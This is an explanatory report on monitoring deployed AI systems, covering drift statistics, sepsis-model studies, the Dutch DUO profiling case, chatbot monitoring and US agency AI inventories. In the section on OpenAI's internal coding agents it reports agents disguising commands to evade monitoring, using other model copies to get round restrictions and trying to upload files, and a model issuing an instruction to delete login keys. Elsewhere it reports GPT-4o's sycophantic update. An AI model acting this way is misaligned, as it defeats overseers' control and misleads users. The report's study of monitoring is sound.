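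With h = 4, the alert would have come in week four, but the lower limit produces more false alarms. If the true error rate stays at 10%, false alarms occur about every 29 weeks on average with h = 4, and about every three years with h = 8. If the rate rises to 14%, the lower limit detects the increase in about three weeks and the higher one in about five. The office might accept the extra false alarms if each one takes an afternoon to check, but probably not if each one suspends the system.

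CUSUM is a type of control chart, a tool that factories developed. Factories have more uniform data than hospitals and more control over how they collect it (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*).

### Tests that allow checking at any time

An ordinary significance test assumes that the analyst decided beforehand when to look at the data. If she runs one at the 5% level every week on new claims, she has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes (1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93). Newer sequential tests limit the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring continues.

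Some sequential tests for rising error rates work like a bet. Suppose an office uses a system to score claims. It starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that more than 10% of the scores are wrong. Each time staff recheck a claim, they multiply the money by 1.45 if the score was wrong and by 0.95 if it was right. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1, so the bet is fair. Someone who starts a fair game with $1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The office can therefore check the total after every claim and treat $20 as an alert, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the system's whole life. If the error rate is 15%, reaching $20 takes about 250 rechecked claims.

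The figure of 250 claims assumes that the error rate rose when the betting began. If the rate stays at the normal 10% for the first 1,000 claims, the dollar typically shrinks to about a hundredth of a cent, and detecting a rise to 15% then takes about 1,000 more claims. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) addresses this problem of detecting a change quickly whenever it comes. One simple remedy is to keep back some of the money for new bets in later weeks.

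Similar tests look for changed inputs by ranking each new case among all the earlier ones. But after a change, the new cases join the comparison pool and make later ones look normal. To avoid this, researchers have compared every case with a fixed reference sample and allowed for the sample's limited size. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates the exact probability of each new rank, given the ranks before it.

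*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests only for harmful changes. Its monitor gives an alert when the model's average loss since monitoring began is too far above a benchmark. However, this average moves slowly. If the error rate is 10% for 50 weeks and then doubles, the average is still under 12% ten weeks later. These methods are promising, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* notes that nobody had yet applied them to the evidence organisations use for governance.

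### Late labels

Labels take longer to arrive for some tasks than for others. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) examines four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. Labels took one to three days for a model that predicts transfers to intensive care, and two to eight weeks for a tool that supports diagnosis. A benefits office may wait half a year for an appeal, so a July accuracy report would describe January's claims. The first labels to arrive may also be misleading, because investigators close easy cases first.

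Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome as a substitute. A hospital that predicts 30-day survival could track how well the same scores predict five-day survival. This works only while the two outcomes remain correlated.

Organisations can also monitor the data supply. In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs and late data worsened before or alongside the models' decline, and were more strongly associated with it than changes in patient demographics were. Any IT department can count blank fields on the day they occur. But the study covers one organisation and shows only associations, so a rise in blank fields is a reason to investigate, not proof that the model is failing.

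### Labels that the system distorts

Waiting for outcomes doesn't give a reliable measure of accuracy if the system itself changes them. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of the 100 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of those 40 from deteriorating. The records show that only 20% of flagged patients deteriorated, so the model looks half as precise as it is. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a "victim of its own success". A hospital that trusts the records might retrain the model or switch it off.

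Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction for precision, the share of alerts that are right:

true precision = observed precision − (model's effect on the outcome rate / share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model lowers the outcome rate by 20 in 1,000, an effect of −0.02, and flags 10% of patients. The corrected precision is 0.20 − (−0.02 / 0.10) = 0.40, the correct value. Estimating how many patients the treatment saved is hard because doctors do not treat at random. Ansari and colleagues tested the method in simulations, and it applies only to yes-or-no outcomes and single predictions. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give cleaner labels, but the researchers point out that it could put those patients at risk.

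Labels can also make a model look better than it is. A widely used definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, counts only patients for whom doctors ordered both antibiotics and a culture. If an alert leads a doctor to order both, the alert may be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, the electronic health record company Epic Systems released a model for predicting sepsis. The model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted, gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), using the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019.

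Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, Epic's model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model identified only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group it could have helped most. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, was 0.63. This was well below the figure Epic had reported; random scoring would give 0.5.

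Some of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to define sepsis. The model performed poorly at Michigan by a clinically meaningful definition, but because the definitions differed, this result was not evidence of drift. A hospital could have discovered the poor performance by testing the model on its own patients.

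Early in the pandemic, drift in patients and their symptoms raised the number of alerts from a sepsis model by 43%, and the model was temporarily out of use, according to Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. The first version of Epic's model also performed poorly in other tests. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that it caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

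Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first, and it did better at every site.

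The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Staff would also have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. The sepsis labels depended on doctors' orders, which the alerts may have influenced. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that any resulting distortion was small.

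The second version's measured accuracy depends heavily on how a hospital calculates it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran it silently in three Massachusetts hospitals, without local adjustment. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged every prediction separately, which is closer to how a nurse experiences the alerts, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

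*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results from another hospital network, where the same model, tested on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. A hospital that changes its definition mid-year could easily mistake the resulting change in AUC for drift.

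### Drift in the field

Dutta and colleagues found no drift in their study, which lasted under six months. Longer studies usually find some, though it may not show in the most familiar measures.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the VA calculates for over 5 million veterans to estimate their risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. The study applied the same formula to 27.8 million yearly records from 2016 to 2021 and treated the top tenth of scores as high risk. It found no significant drift before the pandemic. Over the whole period, however, the share of high-risk patients who died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, adding about 18,288 false positives. Overall accuracy stayed at 89.9% because most patients are at low risk and the model still classed them correctly.

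Most of the decline in accuracy occurred because deaths and hospital stays became about a fifth less common, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. A rule that always flags the top tenth of patients will then be right about a fifth less often, even if it ranks patients as well as before. Flagging fewer patients would therefore help, but retraining the model might not help much.

In Kopanitsa's study, calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, deteriorated first. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the outcome. During the first six months of use, the intensive-care model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, fell only from 0.82 to 0.81. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71. A slope below 1 means the differences between high and low predicted risks are too large. Hospitals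 often set alerts at a fixed level of risk, so poor calibration can change which patients get attention even when the model still ranks them well.

### Why unequal errors stay hidden

A system can also become less accurate for one group while the overall figure hardly moves. Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether scores are wrong for 15% of claimants with disabilities and 10% of other claimants. The usual formula for the number of labelled cases needed in each group is:

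n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.15, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.125. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The result is about 686 cases per group. If the smaller group has 20 labelled cases a month, collecting that many takes nearly three years. If the larger group has so many cases that its error rate is known almost exactly, the smaller group needs only about 316, but collecting those still takes 16 months, and the office may have replaced the model twice by then.

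The office can shorten the wait by rechecking more claims from the small group or pooling data with other offices. It can also accept a higher risk of false alarms, which makes sense if an alarm leads only to a closer look. But even national data may not be enough. Davis and colleagues analysed 1.7 million operations at VA hospitals from 2013 to 2023 and still had too few patients to study racial groups other than Black and White.

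Researchers trained three models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and checked them every quarter for ten years. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. They also ran versions that they recalibrated whenever overall calibration deteriorated. This made the pneumonia predictions more accurate for both groups but did not close the gap between them. For readmission, recalibration brought the accuracy gap between women and men back to nearly its original size, but for pneumonia it had no effect on that gap. An organisation therefore has to compare groups again after each update, even if the update improved the overall result.

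### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch education agency DUO pays larger grants to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple risk profile to help decide whose living arrangements to check. Students got a higher score if they were younger, attended vocational college or lived near their parents. These criteria look neutral, but students with a non-European migration background more often attended vocational college and lived near their parents. More than 350,000 students received a score, and the unequal effect went unnoticed for over ten years, according to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*.

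DUO's staff added to the problem when they chose cases by hand, and an audit of the risk scores alone would have missed this. The consultancy PwC found that staff carried out more checks in areas with many immigrants (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Even students with low risk scores got more visits if they were of non-European descent (*Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, Erasmus Magazine, 2024).

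DUO's inspection results could easily have seemed to justify the profile. Suppose two groups have 1,000 students each, and 5% of each group misuse the grant. If inspectors visit 300 students from the first group and 100 from the second, they will find about 15 cases in the first and 5 in the second. The first group will seem to cheat three times as often, and updating the profile with these labels will send even more inspectors there. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* found that heavier inspection was the main reason for the higher number of violations recorded among students with a non-European background. Inspecting a random sample of students, regardless of their scores, would have given DUO labels without this distortion.

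DUO never evaluated how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). After the agency denied receiving any warnings of ethnic profiling, Erasmus Magazine's *DUO receives multiple warnings about ethnic profiling* revealed that two lawyers and a student had reported their suspicions. In June 2023, journalists reported that more than 95% of students who appealed against DUO's decisions had a migration background. The minister stopped the algorithm and ordered an investigation. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, and a court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid.

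Because of privacy law, DUO did not collect data on students' origins, which made unequal treatment harder to detect. Holstege and colleagues tested a tool that looks for unequal treatment without such data. It starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which high-risk classifications vary most. It then uses separate data to test whether the most unusual cluster differs from the rest. On records of nearly 300,000 students from 2014 and 2019, it identified a cluster with many vocational students who lived near their parents.

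That is nearly a description of the risk profile itself, so it would have told anyone who knew the rules little that was new. The tool measured who got a high-risk label, not whether the label was wrong, and it could not show that the cluster contained more students with a migration background. To find that out, the researchers needed Statistics Netherlands, which matched DUO's records with data on country of birth and origin and returned only totals for each group. DUO could have requested the same comparison in any year without learning where a particular student came from.

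## Monitoring chatbots and AI agents in use

The quality of a chatbot's reply is harder to judge than whether a student lives at her stated address, which DUO's inspectors could check by visiting. Suppose a travel company's chatbot handles a million conversations a month, and a customer asks whether she can get a refund for a flight she no longer needs. The chatbot may state the refund rule correctly but leave out the deadline, give a complete answer that is so long that she stops reading, or give a correct answer about the wrong type of ticket.

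### Why open-ended replies have no single accuracy figure

The company can split quality into narrower questions, such as whether a reply contradicts the written policy or refuses a harmless request, and measure an error rate for each. Averaging these rates could hide a rise in serious errors, because a month with 500 more invented refund rules and 500 fewer clumsy sentences could get the same score as the month before.

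The rates also depend on what customers ask. During an airline strike, the chatbot gets far more refund questions, which are harder than baggage questions. Its overall error rate may rise even if it answers each kind of question as well as before, so the company should compare its results on refund questions with its earlier results on refund questions.

A company using an AI agent has to check the steps the agent took as well as the result. An agent that rebooks the right passenger on the right flight may have opened ten other passengers' files in the process.

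People can't grade a million conversations a month, so companies often use a second language model as a grader. The grader makes mistakes too, which distort the measured rate:

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here s is the share of bad replies that the grader catches, and f is the share of good replies that it wrongly marks as bad. If 1% of replies are bad, s is 80% and f is 2%, the measured rate is about 2.8%. If the share of bad replies doubles to 2%, the measured rate rises only to about 3.6%. But if the share stays at 1% and an update to the grader raises f from 2% to 3%, the measured rate rises to about 3.8%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The company therefore needs a set of human-graded replies to re-estimate s and f after each update. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions.

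### Fast filters and slower review

Providers usually monitor in layers, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Fast filters screen messages and replies during the conversation, slower models review what the filters flag, and other software periodically analyses the stored logs.

A fast filter has to finish before the customer gets impatient, and it has to use little compute because it runs on everything. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes filters that are versions of Claude, the company's language model. Several run at once, each checking for one type of harm. If a filter flags a likely request for spam or malware, the system can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the reply, or in a few cases stop it. Anthropic also compares hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material.

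Users can lose their accounts for repeated violations. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The figure indicates the scale of enforcement, but not how many bans were mistaken or how many abusers kept their accounts.

Malware filters would not catch an invented refund rule, because the reply is polite and looks harmless. Suppose the travel company's chatbot invents such a rule in 100 of its million monthly conversations, and the company adds a filter for replies that promise money. The filter flags 10,000 conversations, or 1% of the total, including 60 of the 100 bad ones. It misses the other 40 because the chatbot used wording that the filter doesn't cover, such as "you won't lose out". More than 99% of the flags are false alarms.

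A larger model can then compare each flagged conversation with the refund policy. It can take a minute over each one because no customer is waiting. If it keeps 54 of the 60 real errors and 2% of the false alarms, staff get about 250 conversations, roughly a fifth of which contain a real error. At five minutes each, that is about three days' work for one person. But the two layers have missed 46 of the 100 errors, and staff who read only the queue will never see them. The escalation protocol should specify who acts next on the 54 they do see.

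### Patterns across many conversations

Some misuse can't be detected from a single conversation. A user who asks an agent to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Anthropic faced this problem in October 2024, when it released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains the company's solution.

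A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), in a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report in which it describes the overall pattern, rates the possible harm and cites the interactions that support the rating. If a human reviewer agrees that the report looks worrying, she reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's others. The random sample is a sensible precaution because the cited interactions will tend to support the report.

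Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. For the purpose of deciding about harm, they rated 96% of the summaries accurate or mostly accurate and 98% complete or mostly complete. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on whole patterns highly reliable but give no figure. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically mentioned. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam.

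This kind of analysis only works if someone stores the conversations. Many regulated companies had bought "zero data retention", under which the provider analyses prompts and replies and then discards them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that on June 9, 2026, the company began requiring 30 days' storage for its most capable models. One reason is that an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will work. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

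Customers in regulated industries found the storage requirement difficult. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative, to be phased in from that autumn. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic there for signs of serious misuse, including stolen login details, and sends any flags straight to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read them. The drawback, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, is that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

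### Clio

Filters and graders look for problems that someone thought of beforehand. Anthropic built Clio, a tool that summarises how large numbers of people use Claude, partly to find the others. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model notes attributes of each conversation, such as its topic.
2. Software turns each topic description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar topics, and groups the conversations that are close together.
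3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short summary.
4. The groups go into a hierarchy, which an analyst can browse from broad categories down to narrow ones.

At the travel company, an analyst might find an unexpectedly large group of people asking about "24-hour refunds" and look into where they got the idea.

The analyst doesn't have to read anyone's conversation. The models are instructed to leave out private information when they note the topic and when they summarise the group. Clio drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to cover a summary that identifies a village of 100 people.

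Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics into the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, researchers found no private information in the final summaries. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the travel company could analyse a month of conversations for roughly $490.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. The company also uses it to look for unexpected behaviour around launches and major world events, and to find harmless topics that its filters flag too often or harmful ones they miss.

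Clio is less suited to finding rare failures. Because it drops small groups, 100 invented refund rules in a million conversations would probably disappear into a much larger group of ordinary refund questions. The analyst also can't tell from an accurate description of the topic whether the answers were right. The published results exclude business customers, so they don't cover a bank's chatbot that runs on Claude.

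Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's privacy protection rests on tests rather than a mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that this protection is adequate. They also report that Anthropic opened Clio to some outside researchers in an August 2026 pilot and commissioned a privacy audit for the pilot, in which testers could not identify any user.

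### The odds of finding a rare failure

A company can also pick conversations at random and have people read them. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of finding at least one example in n random conversations is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The travel company's invented refund rule occurs in one of 10,000 conversations, so p is 0.0001. Like the benefits office's 1,000 test claims, a sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of including the error. For a 95% chance, staff would have to read about 30,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person.

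| Conversations read | Failure in 1 of 1,000 | Failure in 1 of 10,000 | Failure in 1 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The formula holds only if the reader recognises the failure whenever she sees it. If she knows the refund policy only vaguely and notices half the errors, she needs to read 60,000 conversations instead of 30,000. Finding one example also gives her little evidence of how common the failure is.

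Staff can find failures with far less reading if they choose conversations that are more likely to contain one. Among the 10,000 conversations that the travel company's filter flagged, 60 contain an invented rule, a rate of 0.6% instead of 0.01%. Staff who read about 500 of them at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Companies can also target, for example, conversations with a thumbs-down, those from the first days after an update, or those in which an agent could spend money.

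But staff can't learn from flagged conversations how many errors the filter missed. If the 40 unflagged errors are all in Portuguese because the filter works badly in that language, staff could read all 10,000 flagged conversations without discovering the problem. They also need to read a random sample of the unflagged ones, though this gives only a rough upper limit on the missed errors. If they read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate there is below one in 1,000. There could still be almost 990 errors among the 990,000 unflagged conversations.

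Targeted samples also exaggerate how often a system fails. OpenAI tests its models on conversations that represent challenging examples from real use, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* notes that the company deliberately made the set difficult. A model that fails 10% of these cases may fail a much smaller share of ordinary ones. The set is useful for comparing successive versions, but a random sample is better for estimating how often customers encounter failures.

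### What people report

Customers and staff also report problems that monitoring software misses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's records of hundreds of thousands of incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. The incidents occurred in services such as Azure OpenAI, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of them, the figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services.

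Part of the difference may be because 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. One monitor in the study creates an incident report if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would miss a fluent answer that invents a refund rule, because the call itself succeeded. Chen and colleagues classed 14.5% of the severe incidents they examined closely as invalid output, meaning that the service returned a poor result without an error message, or a content filter malfunctioned. Users often reported these incidents.

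The automated monitors' reports of generative AI incidents were also more often false alarms than people's reports were (11.0% compared with 6.6%).

The 38.3% figure comes from one company and fairly early products, and many of the incidents were outages or slow responses. The study couldn't count bad answers that nobody reported, so the figure doesn't show what share of bad answers people catch.

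People mostly report problems they can see and are bothered by. If a chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that she is due a refund, she may give it a thumbs-up and discover the error three weeks later, when the airline refuses to pay. By then she is more likely to call the airline than return to the chat. Sidhu and colleagues note that reports about AI can reach the deployer, the police or the press, so a company that checks only its own feedback button will miss some of them.

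### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Users' approval misled OpenAI in April 2025. On April 25 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

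OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the new version. It had done well on OpenAI's standard tests. In an A/B test, where a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, the small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

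The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Thumbs ratings were also one of the measures in its A/B tests. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, which then looks like an improvement in a test that uses the same ratings. Testing on more users would not have solved this problem.

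After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring early use, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but the fault had reached everyone who used the updated model, so it affected a very large number of conversations within a few days.

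OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early. These changes make sense for sycophancy, but the next unwanted trait may also be one that nobody has written a test for.

### Anthropic's degraded answers

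In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late August. The cause was three separate infrastructure bugs, which the company described that September in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

From August 5, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 25 and 26, engineers introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could make the system drop the most probable next word. On August 29, a routine change in how the system distributed requests across servers made the misrouting much worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

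About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got repeated bad answers while their colleagues noticed nothing. Different bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

An overall quality score could miss the original fault because it averages the affected answers with all the others. Suppose answers from the wrong servers score 20 percentage points lower on a test. If 0.8% of requests go there, the average falls by only 0.16 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with a normal score of 80%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.3 points. Even at 16%, the average would fall by only 3.2 points. Separate scores for each type of server could have shown the full 20-point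 gap in the first week.

Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture what users were noticing, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers knew that people were unhappy but often could not examine the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. This is a real drawback of protecting privacy, although giving every engineer free access would be a poor remedy. Anthropic says it will develop tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing their privacy.

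Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine. Putting complaints and all technical changes, however minor, on one timeline would make such a connection easier to spot. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, which was 30 days after the fault began, though the fix took longer to reach some cloud partners. The company rolled back the other changes between September 2 and 12. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed the problem as resolved on September 17.

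The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use. It also asked users to keep sending reports, because specific examples had helped its engineers isolate the bugs.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

AI laboratories also monitor the agents their own employees use. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents, which write and run software for its staff. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It could read everything an agent saw and did, including its tool calls and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

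A 30-minute delay is short for human review, but an agent can upload a file in seconds. Later review can stop the agent from repeating a harmful action and helps the company correct the model, but it can't undo the upload. To prevent a harmful upload, the company needs a filter or permission check that runs before the agent acts.

OpenAI said its monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local set-ups that the monitoring did not yet reach. Coverage measures how much traffic the monitor reads, not how many problems it catches. A monitor that reads everything but recognises 80% of misbehaviour still misses a fifth of it. The unread traffic is also not a random sample, since an agent on an unusual set-up may have unusual permissions. In October 2026, an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found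 that part of OpenAI's agent traffic was unmonitored, according to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026).

The monitor found agents that had disguised commands to get past monitoring, called other copies of a model to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI explained this by saying that its models can be too eager to finish a user's task and then treat a restriction as an obstacle. It had not detected sabotage, deliberate underperformance or scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own.

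In one case, an automated process asked a model for the time hundreds of times, and the model eventually began to reply with instructions, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, but some outside readers thought the model was trying to make the questions stop. The motive may matter less to a monitoring team at first than the instruction, since a program that obeyed it would have deleted the keys whatever the motive.

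The monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, as well as others. This result is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because the problems employees notice tend to be the obvious ones. If they had reported ten problems, for example, a monitor that misses a quarter of all cases would still have about a 6% chance of flagging all ten (0.75^10 ≈ 0.056). A better test is to create examples of misbehaviour designed to escape detection and count how many the monitor catches. OpenAI's researchers called such testing a high priority.

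If a company uses its latest model to monitor agents that run on the same model, the two may share blind spots, or the monitor might cover for the agent. OpenAI's researchers therefore had several monitors, including older models, check each agent's work. They still preferred to rely mainly on the most powerful models, because the misbehaviour they saw came mostly from a fixation on completing the task. The agents' written reasoning also made such behaviour fairly easy to detect in March.

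## Risk dashboards and inventories of AI systems

OpenAI needed a count of all its coding traffic, including traffic the monitor did not read, to calculate that its monitoring covered 99.9% of it. An organisation that uses many AI systems needs a similar total, which it can get from an inventory, a list of every AI system in use. It can then build a risk dashboard, a regularly updated display of risk measures with thresholds for action. Systems missing from the inventory won't appear on the dashboard.

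The US Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026. It had used machine learning to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes since at least 2021, and by 2024 it had an internal list of 21 AI uses, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that SBA officials could not explain the delay and blamed staff turnover and a lack of documentation. In September, the SBA's inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot project for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

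### What US agencies list

The current rules come from the same memorandum that led VA to monitor its AI scribe, M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to list their AI uses at least once a year and post a public version. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

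For 2025, 41 federal agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of that growth is only better reporting. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase. Its spokeswoman said the agency had started to include research projects and had not changed its use of AI much, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

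Agencies' AI inventories have had errors from the start. When GAO checked 20 agencies' early inventories, 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Some agencies still don't give each use a permanent identifier, so an outsider may not be able to tell a renamed system from a new one.

An organization can list all its AI systems without having assessed their risks. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). By September 2026 it had hundreds, and it had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

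General-purpose chatbots are hard to record in an inventory organized by use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) has agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. A single entry for a chatbot available to 10,000 employees reveals very little about what they do with it. At VA, for example, some employees were using chatbots to write clinical notes.

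### Which uses get monitored

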